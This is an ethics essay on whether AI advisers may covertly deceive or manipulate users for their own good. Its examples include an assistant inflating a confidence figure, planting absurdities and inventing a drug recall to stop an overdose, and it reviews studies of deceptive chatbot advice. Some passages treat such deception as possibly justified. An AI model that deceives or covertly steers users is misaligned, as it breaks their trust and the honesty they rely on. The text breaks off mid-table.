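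According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss denies that manipulation takes away anyone's choice, since manipulators usually count on their targets to choose. She also denies that autonomous people would reject all manipulation, because courtship involves a good deal of it and may even require it. The encyclopedia suggests two replies. False beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their own ends, which reduces their autonomy in some sense, and the manipulation that lovers welcome may not be the wrongful sort. But the first reply doesn't explain what is wrong with the inflated 80% figure, because a user who wants to avoid food poisoning is more likely to succeed if given the false figure.

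Some manipulation even seems to protect autonomy. Suppose a woman has resolved to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping her resolution. The friend probably did the right thing, though it would have been better to find another way. A defender of the autonomy argument can say that the friend reduced her autonomy temporarily to preserve it in the long run. But the manipulation may be troubling simply because the friend could have talked to her instead.

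### A plan the user cannot share

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. He did not object to people being useful to one another. Korsgaard, in *What’s Wrong With Lying?*, gives the examples of a shop clerk, a teacher and a friend who offers a lift to the airport, all of whom serve other people's purposes without anyone wronging them. They know what they are contributing to and can refuse. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, finds in Kant's discussion of false promises a test for when this condition fails. Applied to the rice assistant, the argument is:

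1. Respect requires dealing with people only in ways to which they could assent.
2. Nobody can assent to a plan that works only as long as they do not know about it.
3. Showing 80% in place of 60% works only as long as the user does not know about it.
4. The company therefore fails to respect the user, whatever the user gains.

Korsgaard argues that a person could not knowingly accept a false promise. Suppose someone borrows money and promises to repay it next week, with no intention of doing so. If the lender knows this and hands over the money anyway, they are either making a gift or pretending to accept the promise, because knowing the truth changes what they are doing. Similarly, a user who knows that the assistant shows 80% whenever its estimate is 60% will read the figure as 60%. The user may not mind the practice at all, but it can no longer deceive them. Korsgaard writes that a deceiver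 ensures that "your reason is worked, like a machine".

Kant applied this standard to more than lies. He also disapproved of embellishing a story, or placing a certain emphasis, to be sure of the reaction one wants. On this view, an assistant does wrong, even if it says nothing false, when it dwells on the symptoms of food poisoning to distract the user from how rare they are. Korsgaard notes that every argument comes in some presentation, and that a speaker's charm can draw attention to reasons as well as away from them. Plato recognized this difficulty, but Kant neglected it. Planting an absurdity to make users think about the toxin is a similar case. It would pass Kant's test if it still worked on users who knew that the assistant did this.

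A gain in accuracy does not answer this argument, as Korsgaard explains with two examples about voting. If someone steals your registration card and votes for the candidate you would have chosen, the thief has still wronged you. And if a political scientist proved that a panel of experts would choose better rulers than the public does, most people would not happily give up their votes. They evidently value the vote for more than the quality of the rulers it produces. Korsgaard thinks people likewise have a right to run their own lives because those lives are theirs, whether or not they run them well.

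This directly challenges the defence of covert influence, which begins from the premise that people judge badly in predictable ways. On Korsgaard's view, nobody has permission to lie even if that premise is true. The comparison with voters, who have a right to choose the government, fits some questions better than others, because nobody has a right to decide a factual matter such as whether reheating destroys a toxin. The user does have a right to decide what to do about the rice, based on the evidence the assistant actually has.

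Surprise parties are the standard counterexample. The friends who arrange one have to lie to the guest to keep it secret, and hardly anyone thinks that this wrongs her. Parfit (2002) argues that a lie you would consent to if you could is as innocent as the lies that a surprise party needs. He adds that people can rationally agree in advance even to coercion, as patients did before surgery when there were no anaesthetics. *Respectful Lying* (2016) goes further and rejects the requirement of possible consent as unworkable. It argues that a lie can respect a person's autonomy when the truth would undermine her choices and the lie gets her what she would reasonably think she has most reason to choose.

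Korsgaard could answer that a vote thief can also say "she would have agreed." This reply works against many paternalistic lies, but it does not explain why the surprise party is harmless. White lies are less clear. Praising a dull speech spares the speaker's feelings, but a speaker who wanted to know how it went has grounds for complaint. It seems better to concede that the second premise is too strong and ask what makes the party different. Telling the guest the truth would spoil the surprise she would enjoy. The lie also lasts only a few days, and once she learns of it she can judge for herself whether she minded.

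None of this is true of the inflated figure. Giving the honest figure of 60% would not spoil what the user came for, and the assistant could add that people tend to give its estimates too little weight. The user also never finds out about the inflation unless somebody leaks it. So the counterexample weakens the general principle but does little to defend the company. It does suggest that prior agreement or later disclosure might make some covert influence acceptable, although Korsgaard doubts that anyone who had agreed in general terms to be lied to would go on trusting the liar.

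### What an adviser takes on

People accept bluffing in poker but would object to it from their doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan explains this difference by arguing that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. This suggests an argument that needs no general theory of autonomy or respect. Someone who offers advice invites others to rely on its honesty. Those who accept stop checking certain things themselves, which is much of the point of having an adviser. An adviser who uses this reliance to make them believe something false betrays a trust it asked for, and so wrongs them even if they benefit.

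The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, where failure only disappoints. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. Baier defined trust as leaving something one cares about in another's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. That discretion surely includes the choice of words and examples, and a defender of covert influence could claim that it also includes stating whatever confidence figure would be effective. But a user who asks how sure the assistant is has asked for its estimate, and the assistant's discretion over how to express that estimate does not allow it to change the estimate.

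Onora O'Neill, who also developed the Kantian argument about consent, has long argued that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. People place trust well when they have honest evidence of who is reliable and about what. The company may be right that users trust its assistant too little, but it tries to increase their trust by falsifying the evidence they need to decide how much to trust the assistant. Susser likewise argues that without a guarantee against manipulation, people have little reason to trust technologies that shape their choices.

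One objection is that an AI adviser may be only a tool, and so unable to betray a user's trust. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too low is faulty, but it has not betrayed anyone. Baier distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. People who say they trust a chatbot may only be relying on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time.

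This may be right about the software, but it does not excuse the company. A grocer who tampers with the shop's scales cheats the customers who rely on them. Similarly, a company invites people's trust when it offers its product as an adviser, gives it a helpful manner and encourages them to bring it their questions, even if they never think about the company. Susser wants those who develop and manage such systems to owe users a strict duty of care.

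It is harder to say which firm bears the duty when one trains the model and another puts it into a health app under its own name. A firm that raises the displayed figure has deceived its users. If a firm only buys a model with an overconfident tone, it hasn't deceived them, but it has been careless if it never checked the model for overconfidence.

The argument from the adviser's role is narrower than the other two and, for advisers, probably the most secure. It does not imply that stage magic, courtship or surprise parties are wrong, and it does not require settling whether machines can manipulate. It would also hold under Sophie Gibert's claim, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, because users would have a right to honest advice from those who have offered it. Its weakness is that the terms of the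 relationship can change. If a company advertised a quiz partner that tends to lie, it would not have promised users honest estimates.

### Absolute and outweighable wrongs

Someone who accepts any of these arguments still has to say how much the wrong counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three positions:

- Absolute: manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences.
- Pro tanto: manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it.
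- Prima facie: there is a presumption against manipulation, and in some settings the presumption fails, so that nothing wrong remains.

Kant took the absolute position on lying. He held that one must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Few philosophers follow him, and few take the absolute position on manipulation either. An interrogator seems justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Marcia Baron combines the other two positions. On a view like hers, the presumption against manipulation fails for a feint in football, whereas the interrogator's manipulation still counts as wrong, but the lives at stake outweigh that wrong. So the interrogator should prefer an honest method if one would work, but a footballer has no reason to avoid feints.

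The claim that a wrong can be outweighed is vague until someone specifies what would outweigh it. Korsgaard objects to the common idea that one may break a moral rule when the consequences of keeping it would be very bad. She argues that this leaves unclear how bad the consequences must be and why, if very bad ones can justify a lie, slightly bad ones cannot. She instead proposes a two-level theory in which Kant's ban on deception is the ideal for ordinary life, and special principles apply where living up to it would make a person a tool of evil. One may lie to the murderer in Kant's example because he is concealing his purpose and trying to use one's honesty to help him kill.

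Korsgaard offers a more practical standard for lies told to people for their own good. Lying and force both take a decision away from someone, so such a lie is justified only where force would be. For adults, that means immediate threats to life and limb, or severe mental illness. Many kind lies fail this standard, because people lie to friends who are merely upset but would never think of locking them in a room.

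### A fatal drug combination and a quiz answer

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they are about to take two medicines, and the doses they describe will probably kill them. The assistant says so plainly, but the user replies that such warnings exist only to protect drug companies. The assistant explains how the drugs interact and gives an emergency number, and the user says they have heard enough. The user might still stop if the assistant falsely claimed that the manufacturer had just recalled the pills because a contaminated batch was blinding people.

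The absolute view forbids the assistant from telling this lie, even if the user will die without it. Korsgaard calls it "grotesque" to answer the murderer truthfully and then disclaim responsibility for the result, and it seems grotesque for the assistant to do the equivalent here. On the outweighable view, saving a life justifies the lie if it is likely to work and no honest alternative would.

Korsgaard's own standard gives a less certain answer. The threat to life is immediate, and many people would knock the pills out of the user's hand. But she says that others may interfere only when someone's capacity to make their own decisions is severely impaired, and she warns against treating a decision one dislikes as proof of incapacity. She describes a physician who told a patient that he would probably die of his illness. The patient killed himself, and the physician resolved not to tell patients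 such things again. Korsgaard replies that the patient may have made a reasoned choice that was his to make.

Unlike that patient, who believed his doctor, the user with the pills does not believe the warning and presumably expects to be alive tomorrow. A strict reading would still forbid the lie, because being stubborn and misinformed is not incapacity, but that is hard to accept. Most people would lie to a stubborn friend who wanted to live, then explain themselves and perhaps apologise. The wish to apologise makes sense if the lie was somewhat wrong but the friend's life outweighed that wrong.

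The example is also artificial because its premise is that honest methods have run out. A real assistant could ask what would convince the user, describe truthfully and in detail what dying from the combination is like, or suggest that they wait an hour and ring a pharmacist. It could say openly that it is trying to frighten them. The assistant also has less information than a friend in the room would. The user may be drunk, be a novelist checking a plot, or have mistyped the dose. A user who looks up the recall and finds nothing will have another reason to ignore the true warning.

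At the other extreme, someone playing a quiz at home asks an assistant whether Phil Knight founded ASICS. The assistant is 60% sure he did not, but it could show 80% to make the user more likely to answer correctly. The absolute view forbids this. So does Korsgaard's standard, since nobody would use force to correct a quiz answer. Simple weighing gives no clear verdict because the deception is as trivial as the benefit, though the assistant could just as easily show the honest figure, which counts against deceiving. If the quiz were a bluffing game and the players knew that the assistant bluffed too, the presumption against deception would not apply and no weighing would be needed.

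For everyday advice, then, whether the wrong is absolute matters less than how much it takes to outweigh it. Most questions people bring to an adviser are closer to the quiz than to the pills. The rice is somewhere in between, since food poisoning can be serious, but few people would take leftovers from a stranger by force because they were 60% sure the food was unsafe.

### One adviser and millions of users

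A friend who lies about the pills makes a judgement about one person, but a company whose assistant does so adopts a policy that also applies to people who only resemble that person. Suppose a million users ask about drug combinations in a month, and 100 of them are in mortal danger and would ignore an honest warning. If the assistant recognises all 100 but wrongly puts 1% of the others in the same group, it will also lie to nearly 10,000 others. Saving 100 lives might still outweigh that, but the company would have to defend the lie to everyone it deceived. It could not use the friend's defence for most of them, because they either were not in mortal danger or would have heeded an honest warning.

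Scale also gives new force to Kant's other test, which is whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it. As Korsgaard explains, lies usually work because most people in the same situation tell the truth. If everyone made false promises to get money, nobody would lend any. This is a thought experiment for an individual, but an assistant that answers millions of people comes close to carrying it out, because its policy may shape a large share of the answers people in that situation receive.

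The murderer at the door is an exception to this test because he thinks his purpose is secret, so he would not expect a lie even if everyone lied to murderers. But the user with the pills has just told the assistant everything. If people learned that assistants invent recalls for users who ignore warnings, those users would be the first to suspect an invention, and they would have reason to doubt a genuine recall as well.

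Friends can correct one another's exaggerations, but millions of people who get the same exaggeration from the same assistant may confirm it to one another. If the assistant instead tailors its influence to each user, people cannot easily compare what they were shown. One of Thaler and Sunstein's nudges is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, and Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria could rearrange itself for every person who walked in. Digital services already do something like this. In one of Susser's examples, a fitness app noticed that a user had walked less than usual and offered ten healthy work habits, one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Susser adds that democracy depends on citizens who can decide independently, so hidden influence on this scale harms democracy as well as the individuals who receive it.

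Defenders of covert influence can point out that scale multiplies the benefits too. If an inflated figure prevents one case of food poisoning in every 10,000 conversations, a large company could prevent thousands of cases a year. But scale also makes it harder to claim that only deception will work. Unlike the friend, who has a few seconds to find the right words, a company with millions of users can spend months testing which honest warnings people believe.

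## The view that consent or openness decides the matter

A company could ask its users whether they mind being influenced. A boxer does not wrong an opponent who has agreed to fight, though the same punch would be an assault on a stranger. Similarly, influence that would wrong an unwitting user may be acceptable if the user has agreed to it. A related view, based on openness, permits a method of influence only if those who use it could state it publicly and defend it to the people it affects.

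A practice can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A company might publish an excellent defence of inflated confidence figures, but users who had never agreed to them could still object, just as a patient can refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends. A nervous user might agree in private to let an assistant frighten them, even though the company would be embarrassed to defend the arrangement in public.

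### Four kinds of consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that consent is permission for someone to do something under a certain description. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose. Similarly, someone who signs up for a food-safety assistant has not agreed to one that misreports its confidence. Consent must also be informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of making the decision, and people can withdraw it even if they have agreed many times before.

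Consent to the inflated 80% could take any of these forms:

- Specific consent: the user agrees to this one inflated figure.
- Advance consent: the user agrees that for the next month the assistant may adjust its figures without announcing when.
- Hypothetical consent: nobody asks the user, but the company believes that the user would have agreed.
- Approval after the fact: the user learns of the inflation later and is glad of it.

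Specific consent gives the clearest permission, but here the inflated figure cannot deceive someone who knows about it. Such consent is better suited to influences that still work when people notice them. For example, someone can ask an assistant to frighten them out of eating the rice, and a vivid account of the symptoms may well do so.

A person can consent to a nudge in advance and still be surprised by it. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, sees little to object to when dieters arrange their own fridges so that the carrots are in front, choose a partner who will do the arranging, or take a job at an openly paternalistic company. Bovens adds that picking the carrots because they are in front is still not an autonomous action, even if setting up the fridge was. Advance consent therefore permits a nudge but doesn't turn it into rational persuasion. The permission covers only what was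 described to the person and lasts until they withdraw it.

Hypothetical consent is appropriate only when the person cannot be asked. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because they assume the victim would want to live, but an AI adviser can ask its user directly. The Kantian argument against deception concerns what people could agree to, so a plan can pass that test even if nobody has actually agreed to it.

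Approval after the fact comes too late to count as permission. It can settle a grievance, and it is some evidence about what other users would accept. But a company will hear mostly from people who still use its product, and many of them will approve of the result rather than the method. Their approval may also be a product of the persuasion, since the adviser can influence what users think of it.

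### Consent obtained by manipulation

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, hold that an action is autonomous only if the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of control by others. Manipulation can prevent the last two, which is why medical ethicists widely hold that it makes consent invalid.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. A company that wanted permission for covert influence could use all three. It could make the plain version of its assistant annoyingly slow, describe false figures as "optimised", or tell anyone who hesitated that careful thinkers usually accept. The user might still click "agree", but the click would no longer show that they had decided to allow the influence.

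AI advisers raise a further difficulty, because the system that asks for permission may be the one that will use the techniques. If it uses them in asking, it is already doing what it needs permission to do. A similar problem arises in research. Davis, on the blog of the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R, lists conditions for deceptive studies, including that researchers do not use deception to get people to cooperate.

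Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person understands a proposal and authorises it. The other is effective consent, which satisfies the rules of an institution or a legal system. A signed form can count as effective consent even if the person who signed it understood nothing.

### The publicity test

The publicity test goes back to Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with being made public. *Publicity in morality* (2010) notes that the idea is now most often associated with John Rawls, who traced it through Kurt Baier to Kant. Sissela Bok applied it to deception in *Lying* (1978) by asking whether a liar could justify the lie to reasonable people, including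 those lied to. Thaler and Sunstein applied Rawls's version to nudges, holding that a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens.

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite position. He thought an otherwise wrong action might be right if done in secret, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. Lying was his main example. A few lies may do good, but if people openly accepted them, the general feeling against lying would decay. The makers of the rice assistant could similarly argue that inflation helps as long as few companies do it and nobody talks about it. But each company could say this about itself, and users would have no way to know how many did.

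A method might fail the publicity test because publication would stop it working, or because people would have good reason to reject it. The first kind of failure proves little. Police who announce the date of a raid will find an empty house, but that does not make the raid unjust. The legal philosopher David Luban suggests that such a failure indicates injustice only if whatever defeats the plan has some moral justification. Criminals have no such justification for fleeing, but users who learn that 80% means 60% are right to stop treating it as 80%. The inflated figure therefore fails on Luban's reading too. The planted absurdity is a less clear case, because users who knew about it might skim past the mention of bacteria that pay rent, and the exercise would then fail without having been shown to be wrong.

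The result also depends on how generally someone words the maxim. "Show 80% when the estimate is 60%" would fail if published, whereas "present confidence in whatever way most helps users" would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how general a maxim should be. For AI advisers, a rough answer is that the wording must be specific enough for a user to tell whether a confidence figure is an estimate and whether an odd remark might be deliberate. Users need to know this to decide how to take the advice, which is the point of publishing a policy.

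Passing the test does not show that a method is right. Kant himself wrote that a ruler with irresistible power can safely announce that he will execute rebels. A company whose customers had no alternative could announce just as safely that its assistant manipulates them.

### Announcing a policy and announcing each use

Thaler and Sunstein approve of putting healthy food at eye level but object to subliminal images, even if the government announces that it will use them. Bovens asks what the difference is. In his example, a government splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with people who eat badly. If it announces that it uses such images, it is open about the type of influence but not about each instance, or token, because viewers cannot notice the carrots as they flash by.

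Bovens thinks a nudge is open enough if a watchful person could recognise each instance, work out its purpose and complain. A cafeteria could be completely open by putting up a sign explaining why the fruit comes first, but he doesn't require this because nudges "work best in the dark". Subliminal images fail his standard, and if they were permitted, the government might add advertisements for its own re-election. Experts with special equipment could keep watch, but Bovens thinks it matters that ordinary people can detect the manipulation themselves, because this protects the minority who never wanted the government to nudge them. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* is more precise about what people should be able to work out, namely who is behind the nudge, what they intend and by what means.

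The inflated figure resembles the subliminal image, because a user who rereads the reply will still see only 80%, with no sign that it was inflated. The appeal to fear is more like the cafeteria, since anyone can notice that the assistant is dwelling on the symptoms. The planted absurdity is just as visible, but a user might mistake it for a malfunction unless the company had published its policy. Users who have read the policy know what to look for, and if they can see each use, they can check that the company follows the policy.

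De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist a nudge they cannot see, though some defenders of openness assume otherwise. For instance, someone who checks every food question on a public health website will resist an AI adviser's inflated figure without suspecting it. But Bovens wants people to be able to see a nudge so that they can hold someone to account, and a user who resists by luck or habit cannot do that.

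### Authorised deception in research

Researchers who study the placebo effect often have to give people false expectations. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) describes an experiment in which asthma patients inhaled salt water that the investigators presented as a drug that would either narrow or open their airways. The investigators did not tell the patients about the placebo but reported that all of them had given informed consent, which Miller and colleagues call puzzling.

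Their alternative is authorised deception, which Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, had called "second order consent". Before people enrol, the consent form tells them four things:

- the investigators have deliberately misdescribed some aspects of the study;
- they need to do so to get valid results;
- an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately;
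- the investigators will explain the deception at the end.

People still don't know what the deception is, but they know there is one and can decline. The wording of the warning matters. The form for one study of a stimulant warned only that some information "may be inaccurate". Miller and colleagues consider this an understatement, because the study involved lying to two of the four groups about whether they were getting the drug. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests limiting the deception to a named topic. Researchers might warn people that they could be misled about how well a pill works, while promising to be truthful about everything else.

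Consent is only one of the safeguards on deception in research. The American Psychological Association permits deception only if a study has significant value and no honest method is feasible, and never where researchers expect it to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. In the United States, a review board may waive or alter the usual consent. Under guidance from Oklahoma State University, it may do so only if the risk is minimal, the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without it. Researchers should also give participants the missing information afterwards whenever possible.

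This later explanation, or debriefing, does not replace prior notice. Miller and colleagues compare it to compensation for negligence, which repairs some of the damage but does not cancel the violation of a right. They add that researchers who conceal the use of deception prevent people from deciding whether to take part in deceptive research.

A company that used covert influence in an ordinary assistant would probably have few of these safeguards:

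| Safeguard | Deceptive study | Deployed adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | A warning before people enrol, if the deception is authorised | General terms at sign-up |
| Independent review | A board that can refuse permission | The company's own staff |
| Necessity | Researchers must show that no honest method would work | Nobody outside the company has to agree |
| Debriefing | An explanation when the study ends | No natural end, and often no explanation |
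| Withdrawal | People can leave and take back their data | People can close the account, but do not know what influenced them |

The study in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) shows why a clear ending matters. In it, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with a chatbot, which in some conditions pursued a hidden aim, such as making a lonely person more dependent on AI. The conversation ended after five to ten exchanges, and the researchers told participants about the hidden incentives. By contrast, a companion app with the same aim might keep a lonely person talking for years.

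*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes levels of safeguards for research on deceptive AI, based on what a technique could do rather than what the researcher intends. The lowest level covers brief deception that researchers reveal immediately. The next covers longer deception within a setting that has clear limits or that people have agreed to. An assistant that people consult about food, money and their marriages lacks the clear limits of a game.

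The company seems to have a better case than the researchers in one respect, because the rice assistant is supposed to help the person it deceives, whereas Miller and colleagues note that placebo studies deceive participants for the benefit of science. But the company would find it harder to show that its deception is necessary. Researchers can't study false expectations without creating some, while the assistant could correct users' beliefs about rice by explaining the toxin. Debriefing would also be easier for the company than the table suggests, since the assistant could use its records to send each user a monthly list of the figures it had inflated and its real estimates.

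### Reflection mode and the terms of service

Sabouri and colleagues followed the research model in their own study and debriefed participants afterwards. They caution against using such patterns in real products without users' explicit awareness and consent. They suggest that telling users about the style of advice would be more ethical, for example by offering the probing questions as an optional "reflection mode".

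Suppose the user with the leftover rice finds a switch labeled "Reflection mode: I ask questions before I answer, to help you find gaps in the evidence. This takes longer. You can ask for a straight answer at any time." The user turns it on, can't answer the assistant's question about heat and bacteria, asks for a straight answer and gets one.

The label describes the type of influence, and users can recognise each question as a question, so the mode meets both of Bovens's standards. The user can also leave halfway through a conversation. Consent matters little here because an honest question deceives nobody. It mainly permits the assistant to take up more of the user's time. The label rightly doesn't promise better answers, since the questions produced no measurable gain in accuracy in the experiment. Sabouri and colleagues present the mode as a way to keep the accuracy benefits of making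 people stop and think, but their own result doesn't support that claim for this particular pattern.

The planted absurdities are a harder case for the consent view. A company could offer a "sparring mode" in which some explanations contain a deliberate absurdity. Borrowing from authorised deception, it could promise never to plant one in advice about medicines or emergencies, and to point out each one before the conversation ends. Someone who chose this mode would have no more cause for complaint than a chess player whose coach sets traps. Experiments would be needed to find out whether they would also learn more.

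Suppose the company instead adds a line to its terms of service: "We may adapt the presentation of responses to improve outcomes." The user scrolls past it and clicks "accept". This may count as effective consent, but the user has not authorised anything in Faden and Beauchamp's stronger sense. Even someone who read the line would not learn that a confidence figure might be false, and they could not refuse that one practice without giving up the assistant. Moving the line to the top of the page in large type would help only if the line also became more specific and came with a real choice.

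### If the trick stays secret

Critics object that people cannot give informed consent to a deception without knowing what it is. Miller and colleagues concede that deception is inconsistent with fully informed consent, but they consider authorised deception compatible with its spirit. In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, Clarke also finds deception incompatible with the usual standard of informed consent, and proposes an indirect form of consent that would let some participants rationally choose to take part.

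People often agree to things without knowing every detail. An audience at a magic show knows that the magician will mislead it about cards and coins, but still expects the fire exits to be where the signs say they are. People need to know whatever would affect their decision, such as which subjects an adviser may mislead them about, the risks, who benefits and when the deception will end.

*Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs and Ignorance* denies that false beliefs or ignorance compromise a person's autonomy. If that is right, a user could autonomously agree to a trick they knew nothing about. But it would also weaken the argument that deception wrongs people by making them less autonomous, and so weaken one of the main reasons for asking their consent.

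Asking people to consent to deception also raises practical problems. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* warns that participants who know of a deception will try to guess what it is, and that some may become anxious. People may also object to different parts of a study for religious or personal reasons, and researchers may have no way to find out without revealing the details. An AI adviser could partly solve this by letting users exclude topics from deception. Someone with severe anxiety about food could then rule out tricks about leftovers but still allow tricks in a history quiz.

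Sparring mode could probably meet these conditions, but the inflated 80% could not. To give informed consent, users would have to know that the confidence figures may be too high, and they would then discount them. The company might inflate only some figures, at random, but users would then have reason to doubt even the uninflated ones. So advance consent can justify only influences that still work on people who know roughly what to expect.

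### "They would have agreed"

The company that inflates the figure has an interest in believing that its users would have agreed, and users cannot correct that belief while the practice stays secret. Their answer may also depend on how the question is worded, since many people would agree to "help me trust good advice" but not to "show me false numbers".

Better prediction would not remove the need to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a future in which reliable algorithms or language models predict that a patient who refuses treatment will later be glad to have had it. The usual view is that a competent patient may still refuse, as when a Jehovah's Witness declines a blood transfusion. An assistant that knows its users well might predict their answers accurately, but it would still have to ask them, just as a man who correctly predicts that his neighbour would lend him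 her car has to ask before he takes it.

Predictions also tend to fail for people who are unlike the majority. Bovens imagines a case where there is good evidence that most people who make a certain choice come to regret it, but one person correctly predicts that they will not. Suppose that 90% of a million users would agree to be given inflated figures. A company that relied on hypothetical consent would deceive 100,000 people who would have refused, even though it could have identified them by asking.

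A company may reasonably use such predictions to decide what to offer. If most users would probably like sparring mode, it makes sense to build it and show them the switch. But if the company turns it on for them because they would probably have done so themselves, it is again acting without their consent.

### People who never agreed

Consent covers only what is done to the person who gives it. A user in sparring mode may affect others by cooking for a family, repeating an absurdity to a colleague before the assistant has corrected it, or handing the phone to a child. A doctor who enjoys an adviser that bluffs cannot consent to the bluffing on a patient's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly makes an exception to the consent requirement for cases of severe danger to third parties.

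The objection would be too broad if it ruled out every influence that might spread, because honest mistakes spread too. A company can also reduce the problem by labeling any reply that a user copies or forwards, correcting each trick within minutes, and turning the mode off when a question concerns someone else's health or money.

Some effects on others would remain, and the publicity test is more useful than consent for judging them. Bok's version requires a justification that reasonable people could accept, whether or not they use the assistant. A host may enjoy an assistant that bluffs, but guests who will eat rice prepared on its advice could reasonably insist that it stop bluffing before the meal.

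## Does covert persuasion make people's judgements more accurate?

The case for covert influence depends on whether it makes people's answers more accurate, and the size of any gain depends on what it is compared with. People will usually answer more accurately with a well-informed adviser than with no advice, even if the adviser buries its information in nonsense. To justify deceiving users, a developer would have to show that deception also improves accuracy more than plain advice from the same source. Few experiments have compared the two.

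### Eight ways of giving advice

Sabouri and colleagues made this comparison in the experiment for which they wrote the absurd and probing replies. They asked 98 people to mark 40 short claims true or false and rate how sure they were of each answer. After answering, participants could request advice, which they did about 77% of the time, and revise their answer. They learned whether their final answer was right as soon as they submitted it.

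The researchers divided the claims among eight patterns of advice, so each pattern covered only five claims. The gains below are in percentage points, from before the advice to after it.

| Pattern | Example of the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | States the fact that settles the claim | Significant, but no figure given |
| Step-by-step explanation | Reasons that the Great Wall only had to withstand weapons such as swords and spears, so it did not need reinforced concrete | 21.6 |
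| Planted absurdity | Mentions a baseball player's underwater ping-pong for major-league teams | 17.7 |
| Omission | Gives the years of Martin Van Buren's presidency but not that he was the eighth president | 13.2 |
| Distracting detail | Dwells on why the discoverer of nitrogen called it "noxious air" | 10.3, not significant |
| Misleading hint | Suggests that *How I Met Your Mother*, which takes place in New York, might count as set in Los Angeles because its producers work in Hollywood | Significant, but no figure given |
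| Competing interpretation | Asks whether Ty Cobb's birthplace, Narrows, was part of Atlanta | Not significant |
| Probing question | Asks how Nike and ASICS are connected | None |

Across all the patterns, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.3%. The three deceptive patterns (the absurdity, the omission and the misleading hint) all produced significant gains. This result makes the experiment interesting to a defender of covert influence, because people were right more often even after receiving advice designed to confuse them.

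But these gains are measured against receiving no advice. Sabouri and colleagues call step-by-step explanation the most effective pattern in one passage and plain advice the most effective in another, and they give no figure for plain advice. Both patterns are honest, so the most effective one did not involve deception, whichever passage is correct.

The researchers expected absurdities and omissions to leave people less accurate than plain advice did, but they found no significant difference. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the patterns lead to equally accurate answers. The odds of a correct final answer were 1.39 times as high with absurdities as with plain advice, and 0.74 times as high with omissions. If plain advice left people right 75% of the time, those ratios would mean about 81% with absurdities and 69% with omissions, differences large enough to matter to a developer.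 Each claim also appeared with only one pattern, so a pattern that happened to get easier claims would look better than it was.

Sabouri and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who notice a bad adviser start to examine the claim more carefully, but they did not check whether participants noticed. A simpler explanation is that the deceptive advice often contained the answer. For example, the absurd reply about "generous gases" still described them as odourless and slow to react, which was what the claim asserted. One participant who commented on the competing interpretations "eventually stopped reading the doubtful questions" and relied on the correct statement that came before them. People like this benefit from the true part of the advice and learn to ignore the rest, so leaving out the rest would help them more.

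Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which advice worked. They liked the distracting details best, although these did not significantly improve accuracy, and ranked plain advice in the middle. They liked the misleading hints and competing interpretations least. Their confidence rose after every kind of advice, including the probing questions, which did not make them more accurate. A company that judged its patterns by users' approval or confidence could easily choose the wrong one.

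### How suspicion alone can raise the score

The experiment's main weakness is that 26 of the 40 claims were false. Someone who answered "false" every time would have scored 65%, better than participants did before they took advice. Any pattern that makes people more suspicious can therefore raise their score without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Researchers call a general leaning towards one answer response bias.

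Suppose people start out right about 56% of the true claims and 56% of the false ones. Some advice then makes them readier to answer "false", so that they are right about only 40% of the true claims but 72% of the false ones. Their total score is now:

0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 72% = 60.8%

The score has risen by nearly five points, but people are no better at telling true claims from false ones. Before the advice, they accepted 56% of the true claims and 44% of the false ones, a gap of 12 points. Afterwards they accept 40% of the true claims and 28% of the false ones, and the gap is still 12 points. If half the claims had been true, their score would have stayed at 56%.

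The effect could be much larger within a single pattern. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge the problem of response bias, but they do not report how many of each pattern's five claims were false. They assigned the claims at random, so any given pattern had about a 42% chance of getting four or five false ones. The same shift towards "false" would then have produced very different results:

| False claims among the five | Score before | Score after | Change in points |
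|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 52.8% | −3.2 |
| 3 | 56% | 59.2% | +3.2 |
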